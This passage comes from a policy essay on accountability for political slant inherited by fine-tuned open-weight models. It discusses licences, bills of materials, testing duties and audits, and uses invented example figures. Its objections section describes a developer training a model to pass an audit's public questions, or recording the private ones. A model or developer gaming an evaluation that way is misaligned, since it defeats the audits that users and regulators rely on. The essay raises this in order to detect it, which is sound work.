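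The argument from profit is about fairness. A company that earns money from an activity should arguably bear the harm that the activity regularly causes, and it can spread the cost across its customers. This argument applies more strongly to Harvey or Cursor than to a hobbyist who uploads a free model. It applies less clearly to originators, since a free download earns Alibaba nothing directly but may bring customers to its cloud business.

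Legal reach is a practical rather than a moral reason for holding a company responsible. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) expects many deployers to be in the UK and many developers to be outside UK regulators' jurisdiction. Regulators can more easily create incentives for domestic companies, but they may choose a company because it is within reach, even if it can do little about the problem.

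### Originators

The originator does more than anyone else to cause most inherited slant, and if it corrected the model before release, every later copy would include the correction. If 100 modifiers each paid for a correction like the one estimated earlier at $205,000, they would spend $20.5 million in total on much the same work.

A Chinese originator may not be free to make that correction, because its government requires approved answers. Thompson argues that acting under compulsion, with only bad options, doesn't remove responsibility, but that anyone assigning blame has to specify which options were realistically open. China's rules cover services offered to the public in China, so on paper a company could publish a second, less slanted version for foreign developers. Colville and colleagues found almost no information guidance in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so such releases are at least possible.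 It is much more doubtful that the authorities would tolerate a model that its maker advertised as free of official positions.

Regulators elsewhere could still put duties on originators, and some researchers think regulation should start with them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, recommend that when governments regulate the developers of powerful models, they also require those developers to consider how others might modify the models. They focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and don't discuss political slant. Many of the measures they list, such as monitoring customers' fine-tuning and withdrawing access, depend on control that an originator gives up when it publishes the weights, and they accept that many would be impractical for open models. Testing before release and sharing information about a model's limits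 would still work.

An American originator has fewer excuses, because no American law required the refusals discussed earlier. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes these refusals, including those of Meta's Llama, as possible "free speech infringements by proxy". In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, cautions that nobody knows the cause, and that inadequate checking could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Meta could have found Llama's refusals with a few dozen prompts.

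Suzor wants AI companies to disclose how they train, test and fine-tune their models, and when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced the output. Disclosing that influence would be especially valuable to a modifier, who can't learn about it from the weights. It is also the disclosure a Chinese company would find hardest to make honestly. The Oversight Board can't require any of this. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the Board issues binding recommendations only to Meta, and it made none here.

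### Licences that disclaim liability

Most originators already disclaim this responsibility in their licences. The MIT licence, for example, offers software "as is", without any warranty, and rejects liability for claims arising from its use. There is a good argument for such terms. Someone who gives a model away can't foresee thousands of uses and earns nothing from them, and might not publish at all if each one could lead to a lawsuit.

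Calabresi and Hirschoff's discussion of warnings suggests when this is reasonable. They imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning doesn't make the user the cheapest cost avoider, because the user can't tell who is at risk, whereas the manufacturer could develop a safer product or a way to identify those users. If the manufacturer sold the product with a test that let users check whether they were at risk, the duty might shift to the user. It would shift more easily for a cosmetic with many substitutes than for the only drug that could save the user's life.

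A general disclaimer is weaker than a warning because it doesn't identify any particular risk. But if modifiers received a ready-made test for slant and could choose among several base models of similar quality, they would be in much the same position as the cosmetics buyer, and it would be fair to expect them to choose carefully. At present there are plenty of base models but very few shared tests, so the originators' disclaimers shift the risk to people who can't easily measure it.

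A disclaimer also affects only those who accept the licence. A member of the public who asks a chatbot a question has no agreement with the originator. Companies further along the chain can shift risk among themselves, for example through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Brown warns that smaller companies often can't negotiate such terms with large suppliers. The same paper describes a 2023 US cybersecurity strategy that proposed to stop software makers from disclaiming liability by contract, while protecting those that took reasonable care.

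Some licences could discourage correction. CEPA quotes a Tencent licence that prohibits uses that violate or disrespect "the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions", and argues that this could cover outputs about the Cultural Revolution or Taiwan's international status. A modifier who trained a Tencent model to discuss both frankly might be in breach, and CEPA says that a Chinese court would hear the dispute. It gives no example of a company enforcing the clause in this way, so the risk is speculative. CEPA proposes hearing disputes in a neutral forum, such as Singapore or London, and creating an international standard for licences. Neither would matter much for models under the MIT licence, which has no such clause and doesn't name a court.

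### Modifiers

A modifier chooses the base model, can change its weights and usually earns money from the result. Brown cites an American case that supports giving modifiers a duty to test. A wheel that Buick had bought from another manufacturer collapsed on one of its cars and injured the driver. In 1916 New York's highest court held that Buick could not sell the car without "ordinary and simple tests" of its parts. Buick had real insight into how the car was made, which neither the driver nor the dealer had.

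Like Buick, a modifier assembles a product from a part that its customers can't inspect. But a weak wheel obviously fails a strength test, whereas a slanted answer may look normal to an engineer who doesn't know the subject. The case therefore supports a duty to run reasonable tests more clearly than a duty to remove every flaw those tests might miss.

A developer that sets out to correct a model's inherited behaviour can still miss much of it. When the China Media Project tried Perplexity's R1 1776, the model handled most sensitive topics with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and dismissed criticism over Xinjiang as false accusations. A start-up that couldn't afford Perplexity's experts would probably do worse.

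Requiring every modifier to test would also be very expensive relative to the benefit. At the earlier estimate of $23,000 per test, checking all 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face would cost about $3.9 billion, mostly for models that nobody uses. If Qwen derivatives follow the pattern of the whole site, about 1.5% of them, or 2,550 models, account for nearly all the downloads. Using shared materials to test only those models would cost about $3,220 each, or $8.2 million in total. A duty that begins when a model reaches a certain number of users, or when someone sells it, seems much easier to defend than one that begins with any fine-tune.

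Williams and colleagues also want to limit duties to some modifiers, but their criteria concern the changes a modifier makes, and the problem with inherited behaviour is usually that the modifier failed to change something. In their sketch, a modifier of an already regulated model would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risks. If a regulator counted political refusals as safeguards, Perplexity would have to register because it removed them, while a company that left R1's slant alone would not.

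Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance, partly to test requirements before making them compulsory. The China Media Project asks policymakers to consider whether voluntary measures are enough. Guidance would at least make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know what was expected of them, since Williams and colleagues note that courts may consider it when deciding whether a developer acted with reasonable care.

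### Hosts and "shared responsibility"

The best-known formula for dividing the work is "shared responsibility", which Nvidia cited when it offered DeepSeek's R1. On its model pages, Nvidia tells developers to work with their own model teams to make sure a model suits their industry and use. For a later version of R1, Nvidia states that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA".

This description is accurate, and Nvidia is right that it can't know every customer's use, but it is an incomplete way to divide the work because it leaves unclear what Nvidia itself will check. Brown warns that responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody considers a risk properly, and cites interviews in which 27 AI practitioners acknowledged harms but consistently saw addressing them as someone else's job. Thompson similarly argues that when everyone in an organisation is responsible, no one is likely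 to do anything.

Nvidia's position is weaker when it modifies the model. It uses the same wording for a compressed copy of R1 that it published under its own name on Hugging Face. Nvidia can reasonably leave customers to judge whether a model suits their business, but it did the compression and could most easily check whether that had changed the answers. With shared prompts, generating and judging the extra answers would cost a few hundred dollars.

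A download site such as Hugging Face makes none of the derivatives it stores, so it has little causal responsibility for them, and it would become a modifier itself if it tried to correct them. But it can see which derivatives people download most, and it could run one set of tests on all of them for far less than the modifiers would pay separately. The main objection is the power this would give the site. If a model had to score well on questions about Taiwan to stay on the site, one company's view of a contested question would apply to most of the world's open models. Publishing the results without removing any models would largely avoid this problem, though a low score could still damage a small developer. The site also couldn't test models that companies keep private.

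### Deployers and the "raw materials" view

Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, argued against banning Chinese models, telling Semafor, "These are raw materials. It's software." On this view, a base model is like steel, and whoever makes the finished product should answer for it. The same steel goes into bridges and teaspoons, so it would make little sense to regulate both at the steelworks.

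Whether an inherited slant matters depends heavily on what people ask the product, and the deployer knows best what they ask. Brown cites a group of European civil society organisations that considered deployers best placed to provide human oversight and to carry out testing for a specific use.

But a builder buys steel to a specification and can have a sample tested for strength, whereas base models come with scores for maths and coding and almost nothing about their political answers. The civil society groups also thought moving all obligations downstream would make systems less safe, because downstream companies often lack the skills and access to change anything. Semafor reports that financial firms worry about how a model with inherited censorship would describe risk in China's property sector. A bank can decide that this question matters, but it may have no practical way to check whether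 the answer is slanted.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, would extend some accountability to end users and add more monitoring of outcomes. Users can reasonably be expected to check an answer that looks odd but not to notice a missing fact, so monitoring by the deployer seems more promising for catching slant.

### Public bodies and independent auditors

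Thompson would solve the problem of many hands by giving someone the new job of watching for structural faults and proposing changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if this doesn't happen. Thompson wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two conflict, because the best information often comes from close contact with the people under review.

The Oversight Board illustrates the tension between independence and access. Meta funds it, which would normally be a reason for doubt. But according to The Next Web, Meta had no role in the research, and Llama was among the models that drove the gap between restrictive and freer countries. The Board therefore seems to have been independent enough to criticise its funder, but it couldn't establish why the models refused. A private auditor could get better access by signing a contract with the developer,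 but would then depend on that developer for its fee.

Government funding could prevent much of the duplicated work. A public body could pay once for the prompts, documented facts and checked answers that make up most of the estimated cost of a test or correction, and other modifiers could then reuse them.

Many people would object to any government, not only China's, deciding what a model should say about politics. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with the Oversight Board's evidence of an actual problem. An agency that punishes distortion needs an official view of the undistorted answer, and that view could change with the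 administration.

The objection is much stronger for correction than for testing. A government that pays for test questions influences what people look for, but others can add questions or score the answers differently. If it pays for the training answers, its wording may end up in the weights of hundreds of products. Publicly funding shared prompts and having several independent groups do the scoring would save less money but seems considerably safer.

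### A coding assistant and a public-information chatbot

Suppose that two companies fine-tune the same Chinese base model. One sells a coding assistant to software developers. The other sells a chatbot to a city council, which uses it to answer residents' questions in eight languages about housing, immigration, health and current events. Both products inherit the same slant, and 20% of their answers on sensitive Chinese subjects are misleading. The other figures are also invented:

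| | Coding assistant | Council chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share on sensitive subjects | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Misleading answers per year | 3,650 | 14,600 |
| Answers that a half-successful correction would fix in a year | 1,825 | 7,300 |
| Harm per answer at which a $205,000 correction pays for itself in a year | $112 | $28 |

The council's chatbot has one-fiftieth of the coding tool's traffic but produces four times as many misleading answers. The harm per answer is probably greater too. A programmer who asks the coding tool about Taiwan is most likely curious and can look elsewhere in seconds. A resident who asks the chatbot whether it is safe to return to Xinjiang may trust the answer because it comes from the council, and may act on it.

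These numbers make the comparison look more exact than it is. Nobody knows how much harm a misleading answer does, and Judge Hand himself doubted that anyone could quantify the terms of his test. An average also doesn't show whether nearly all the harm falls on a few people.

The easiest remedy also differs. The coding company could instruct its assistant to decline political questions that have nothing to do with code, which would take almost no effort and deprive its customers of little. The same instruction would make the council's chatbot useless to the people who most need an answer, so the council's supplier would have to correct the model or choose another base, and test the result in all eight languages.

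Calabresi and Hirschoff draw a parallel with lawnmowers. If someone drives a mower along a pavement, the driver is better placed than the manufacturer to judge the risk. If a mower throws up stones, a notice telling owners to avoid stony ground doesn't settle who is responsible, because the manufacturer can predict that people will mow there anyway. Asking a coding assistant for a history of Tibet is closer to driving the mower on the pavement, unless the company can see from its records that thousands of customers use the tool as a general chatbot.

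The coding company should still test whether its assistant writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject, a concern the House committees' report raised about some Chinese models. A developer building a website for a Tibetan charity could receive code with a security flaw and have no reason to suspect the cause. The company should compare the code its assistant writes for such a client with the code it writes for a client that is identical except for the sensitive subject. It has the engineers to do this, and its customers would struggle to do it.

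For the chatbot, the supplier should run the main test and tell the council which base model it used, since it chose the base and can change the weights. The council should specify the languages and subjects that matter to its residents, review a sample of real conversations, and stop using the chatbot for a subject if the supplier can't fix it. It can write all of this into the contract before it pays. If the coding company later offers the council its own model, the council could learn almost nothing about how that model answers residents from the company's earlier tests of secure code.

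## What an audit or disclosure requirement would need

A council that negotiates with its supplier can write the tests it needs into the contract. Most buyers and modifiers can't, so they have to rely on published standards and records. The claim that no common standard covers derivative models is nearly right but needs at least one qualification.

### Existing standards

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and system operators to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use. It counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, and an organisation that deploys a model as a system operator. A company following the standard would have to test Alibaba's Qwen again before building on it, even if Alibaba had already published results. A system operator that chose a poorly documented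 model would also have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the document with users.

However, the standard covers only security and doesn't specify which evaluations to rerun. A company could comply by checking whether attackers can manipulate the model, without asking it about Taiwan. The standard recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them, and European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Still, ETSI has accepted that a modifier shouldn't rely on the originator's tests. Extending the rule to slant would mostly require specifying which questions to ask the model.

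*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) describes a looser approach in the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. According to the paper, the framework emphasises understanding a system's components, where its data came from and its dependence on third parties. A developer who took this seriously when modifying a model would record the base model, but the framework is voluntary.

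### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, anyone with the list can check whether their own software contains that component. Several groups have extended the idea to AI, where the components include models and datasets. If researchers found that one release of Qwen gave dangerous health advice in Arabic, for example, a hospital could look up whether its chatbot descended from that release.

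The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a list of elements for such a record. One element covers the model's lineage, including models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning, so the record for a Llama derivative trained on R1's outputs would list both Llama and R1. But the group says the elements are "not mandatory", and none is a test of how a model answers questions on contested subjects. Friedman and Leiserson, who count 48 elements in the list, object that it can't serve as a baseline if nobody has to meet it. They also think some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

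Most software bills of materials use one of two file formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and both now have fields for AI. A record can conform to the AI profile of SPDX 3.0.1 without naming a base model, because the profile's conformance rules concern only the licence. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a test version of the next release, with better information on provenance and 76 types of relationship between components, up from 59. These changes help modifiers who want to record a model's lineage but don't require others to record it.

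OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* advises modifiers to record transformations such as fine-tuning, quantisation and adapters, and to list the models they started from as "ancestors". Its example identifies Unsloth's copy of a small Llama model by version, but identifies the ancestor, Meta's original, only by name. A tester often needs the exact release, as with Rakuten AI 3.0, which could have come from either of two versions of DeepSeek-V3. CycloneDX also has fields for benchmarks and fairness assessments, so a modifier could include slant-test results without a new format.

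### Proposals for reform

Colville and colleagues want the EU to amend the AI Act so that companies must prominently disclose any third-party foundation model behind a product. They argue that this would add no financial or bureaucratic burden. That is nearly true for a company that downloaded Qwen directly. A company that started from a merged model with an incomplete history would have to trace the missing parts or admit that it didn't know them.

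They also want sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to restrict access to outdated models that score poorly on safety tests, or at least warn users about them. This makes sense for dangerous information, since some older models readily explain how to make drugs or explosives. But a model's age is a poor guide to its slant. Yang and colleagues found that state-aligned framing rose across four generations of Qwen models while refusals fell. A warning about slant should therefore be based on tests of the particular release.

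Colville and colleagues' proposal to retrain Chinese models with public computing power includes research into which methods remove information guidance most thoroughly. That research could be worth more than the computing power, because expert work makes up most of the cost of a correction and developers have tested their corrections in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. The researchers suggest a dedicated EU fund for work on AI and information manipulation, and name the Digital Europe Programme's €1.6 billion budget for AI testing and research as another possible source of funding.

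Friedman and Leiserson would start with purchasing. Governments and companies would require suppliers to know which models and datasets their products contain, to record what they don't know, and to answer questions about particular components, such as whether a product contains anything from DeepSeek. The payment card industry already has a similar rule, which requires an inventory of third-party software components but doesn't prescribe its format. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that customers would never see the records and would have to trust the supplier's answers, but they think contract law and penalties for false claims would help if the requirements were clear enough.

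They would make a full AI bill of materials compulsory only after governments, companies and open-source developers had agreed on its contents. Otherwise, suppliers might have to fill in a different form for each customer and would probably oppose the requirement. Colville and colleagues want a legal duty sooner. These positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because naming the base model takes one field, which could be required before the other 47 are agreed.

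Xu and colleagues suggest embedding machine-readable licence histories in a model's weights, though they describe the technology as immature. Suzor wants independent experts to assess models continuously. CEPA wants governments to agree on a standard for open-weight licences, and wants investors to encourage start-ups to read a model's licence before building on it.

### Who must disclose and who must test

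A rule could require almost everyone who publishes or sells a derivative to name its base model, which they can usually do in a minute, or to write "unknown" if they don't know it. It could require far fewer companies to test for slant. Testing is expensive, so whether a company has to do it should depend on how people use the product.

The amount of computation used to modify a model would be a poor trigger for the requirement, since even a thorough correction like Perplexity's falls far below the EU's one-third threshold. A trigger based on changes in behaviour would be circular, because a modifier would have to test the model to learn whether testing was required. It would also exempt a company that left the base model's slant unchanged.

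The number of users isn't enough by itself either. In the earlier example, a threshold of 100,000 requests a day would cover the coding assistant but exempt the council's chatbot, which gave more misleading answers. The duty to test should therefore begin when a product reaches a certain number of users or when its supplier sells it for a sensitive purpose, such as public information, education or immigration advice.

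Users, customers and regulators need different amounts of detail. A user needs to know the base model and any serious problems found in testing. A company that buys or modifies the product needs the full record. An auditor or regulator may also need information that the supplier has good reason to keep private, such as its system prompt. The supplier and the originator shouldn't be able to cancel the duty to inform users by private agreement. Cursor and Moonshot may have waived the display clause in Kimi K2.5's licence this way.

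Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record missing information as "known unknowns", partly because many large developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. This would be especially useful for distillation, because a blank field for teacher models could mean either that there was no teacher or that the modifier never asked whether there was one. An entry of "unknown" would give the next modifier a reason to investigate.

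### Tests and auditors

ETSI's rule lets the company choose which evaluations to run. A rule on slant should at least require the three-way comparison described earlier, in the languages customers use and on the version the modifier serves.

The rule should also require separate scores for refusals and slanted answers. The Oversight Board asked ten models whether people should support or protest against various governments. According to Suzor, the models refused at similar rates for free and repressive countries, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the repressive ones. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this difference. The models often cited the danger to protesters. That may be sensible advice, so a person would have to read the answers before calling them slanted.

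A government could pay several groups, such as universities and press-freedom organisations in different countries, to write questions and score answers independently, so that the result doesn't depend on a single view of neutrality. Each group could publish some of its questions and keep the rest private.

An auditor has to test the model that customers use. For downloadable weights, the auditor can check this with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. ETSI's standard already requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they supply. If the product is only available as a service, the auditor needs private access to it, with and without the system prompt, and should later repeat some questions as an anonymous customer. Without these checks, the auditor could test one version while the supplier serves another. Perplexity made this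 mistake in its own testing of the smaller R1 1776.

To keep auditors from depending on the companies they audit, a public body could collect a fee from suppliers and assign auditors at random. Auditors would also need the right to publish their findings and shouldn't sell competing models. Qualified auditors might be hard to find, because the work requires knowledge of language models, Chinese politics and several languages.

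### When a result should require action

D − U is a better measure than the share of slant remaining for deciding whether a supplier must act. It is the derivative's gap between sensitive prompts and controls, minus the same gap for the unrelated model. If a base model has a slant of only two points and the derivative keeps all of it, the share remaining is 100% even though the problem is small.

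In the invented test used earlier, D was 15 points and U was 3, so the difference is 12. With 300 sensitive prompts and 300 controls for each model, the standard error is

√[(0.18 × 0.82 + 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 300] ≈ 0.030

or about 3 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 6 to 18. If the rule required action when the whole range was above 5 points, this supplier would have to act. If the difference were 8 points, the range would include 5, and the supplier should run a larger test. The calculation treats the prompts as independent, so a test with many wordings of the same few topics would need a wider range.

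Some answers should require action even if they occur only once, such as a council chatbot telling a Uyghur resident that it is safe to return to Xinjiang. The supplier could retrain the model, block the subject, make the model answer from reliable sources, or change the base model.

It is debatable whether a regulator should set the limit. For most products, the regulator could instead require suppliers to publish the result and let buyers decide what to accept. A legal limit is easier to justify for something like an asylum tool, whose provider already has to correct biases that could harm fundamental rights.

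### Passing the duty to the next modifier

Each modifier should pass on the record it received and add its own entry. This should be compulsory, since in Xu and colleagues' simulations, declarations began to help well before everyone complied.

Software could do most of the record-keeping. Some quantised models come as a single file containing the weights, the default settings and the prompt template. A record of the model's lineage could go in the same file, and a fine-tuning program could copy it into the new model automatically. A modifier could still delete the record, but wouldn't lose it by accident.

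The test results may no longer be true of the new model, so the next modifier should test again if its product meets the threshold. Retesting with shared materials would cost about $3,220 by the earlier estimate. If several companies modify a model and none of them tests it, the duty should fall on the one that sells the product to the public.

### A sample record

The record below is for Tern, a chatbot that Quayside Software sells to city councils. Tern, Quayside and all the other models, companies and results are invented.

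| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Tern 2.1, released 3 November 2026 |
| Modifier | Quayside Software, United Kingdom |
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e…09ab |
| Base model | Aster-30B-Chat, release of 12 May 2026, from Aster Lab, China; hash 51d0…e7f2 |
| Teacher model | Corvid Large, which wrote 18,000 of the training answers |
| Changes | Fine-tuning on 60,000 examples about council services; storage at eight bits |
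| Licence | Apache 2.0 for both Aster and Tern |
| Unknown | Aster Lab's training data; which of its training choices were meant to satisfy Chinese content rules |
| Intended use | Public information for residents |
| Test | 300 sensitive prompts and 300 controls per language, three runs each, at eight bits, with the product's system prompt |
| Testers | Quayside; an outside auditor repeated a third of the test with private prompts |
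| Gaps in English | Base 30 points, Tern 8, unrelated model 3; 19% of the slant remains |
| Gaps in Urdu | Base 28 points, Tern 9, unrelated model 4; 21% remains |
| Gaps in Simplified Chinese | Base 44 points, Tern 25, unrelated model 5; 51% remains |
| Main remaining fault | Missing facts about Xinjiang and Tibet; refusals below 1% |
| Action | Tern answers questions about Chinese politics in Chinese only from a published list of sources; retest due in January 2027 |
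| Not tested | Images, Traditional Chinese, hidden triggers |
| Next modifier | Keep this record; test again after training, merging or a change of precision |

Residents would see a much shorter notice, such as "Built on Aster-30B from Aster Lab, China. Answers in Chinese about Chinese politics may leave out important facts."

CycloneDX already has a place for most of the entries before the test. The most important addition is the results by language. Tern's gap averages 14 points across the three languages, which would hide that its Chinese answers are about three times as slanted as its English ones. Few companies would volunteer a figure like that, which is a good argument for making the record compulsory.

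### What each approach would have caught

The table applies three approaches to cases described earlier. The entries are judgments about what would probably have happened.

| Case | Naming the base | The developer's own test | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0's unnamed base | Yes, at launch | No, unless the results named the base | Yes, by comparing weights |
| Composer 2's unnamed base | Yes, at launch | No, unless the results named the base | Yes, with Cursor's cooperation |
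| Abeja's official answers on Xinjiang | No, Abeja had named Qwen | Yes, with a short test in Japanese | Yes |
| NurAI's answers on Taiwan | No, but it would suggest what to test | Doubtful, since Zetrix may have wanted some of them | Yes, if it included typing errors |
| K2-Think's answers on UAE prisons | No, and it might direct attention to China | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, if it included the UAE in Arabic |
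| Refusals in the compressed R1 1776 | No, Perplexity had named R1 | No, Perplexity tested a different copy | Yes, if it used the served copy |
| Llama 4 Maverick's refusals about Xi Jinping | No, Meta was the originator | Yes, with a few dozen prompts | Yes |

Disclosing the base model would have solved both cases about a hidden origin but none of the cases about slant. It would still make the other two approaches take less work, because a tester who knows the base model can choose better questions and reuse earlier results.

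The developer's own test is most likely to work when the developer doesn't want the slant, as Abeja presumably didn't. It works badly when the developer approves of the slanted answers or tests the wrong version of the model.

Outsiders found all five of the slant problems in the table. They needed no special access, because they could download the models or use them as a service. These cases make outside audit look best, but the comparison is unfair to self-testing, because the public rarely hears about problems that a company finds and fixes before release.

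Random audits could combine the two approaches at a reasonable cost. Suppose the roughly 2,550 Qwen derivatives that account for nearly all downloads each published a test result. Auditing all of them from scratch at $23,000 each would cost about $59 million, while auditing a random 5% would cost about $3 million. A company that published a false result would have a 1 in 20 chance of being audited each year, and a regulator could audit products used in sensitive areas more often.

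### Objections

Any testing rule would burden small developers most, because a test costs about the same for a product with a hundred customers as for one with a million. Thresholds would exempt hobbyists, and shared materials would make the test much cheaper for everyone else. A start-up that sold chatbots to councils would still have to pay, but a few thousand dollars seems reasonable for entering a market where mistakes can do serious harm. The rule might also push small companies towards base models with good published records, which would disadvantage new originators but give them a reason to test their models before release.

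A developer could train a model to pass the audit's public questions, but private questions make this easier to detect. Suppose a model gives slanted answers to 3% of 300 public prompts and 15% of 300 private ones on similar topics. The 12-point gap is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor would have to run the weights on its own machines, since a supplier that hosts the test can record the private questions. Training on the public questions still has some benefit, because a model that has learned to describe the Tiananmen crackdown accurately is better than one that hasn't, even if its developer only wanted a higher score.

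A more serious objection is that a requirement could help the state control opinion. China already tests models against official standards, and a Western government could use a test for foreign propaganda to punish views it disliked. Naming the base model carries little of this risk. Publishing several groups' scores carries more, because whoever chooses the groups can influence the result. A legal pass mark carries the most, so it should apply only to a narrow set of uses and rest on documented facts. Even then, a government could gradually widen the set, though courts and published scoring rules would make this harder.

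A good result might also give buyers false confidence. Someone who read only that R1 1776 had no refusals in English wouldn't expect it to repeat official positions in Chinese. A record can list what the tester didn't cover, and its results can expire when the supplier changes the model, the system prompt or the search tool. Friedman and Leiserson warn that a bill of materials can't capture how a system behaves at a given moment. But many buyers will look only for a pass, whatever limits the record lists. Publishing the gaps for each language instead of a certificate would help somewhat.

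Finally, many modifiers are outside the reach of any one country's regulators, but a rule can still apply to whoever sells the product locally. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the United States already does something similar with hardware. Under a law passed for the 2023 fiscal year, government contractors must certify that they don't use components from three Chinese companies. CEPA suggests using digital trade agreements to develop shared rules and better enforcement between countries.

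People who download a foreign derivative and run it themselves have no local seller to hold responsible. Hugging Face could require uploaders to fill in the base-model field and could label models whose uploaders refused. An uploader could lie, but if the weights are downloadable, anyone with a copy of the suspected base model could check.
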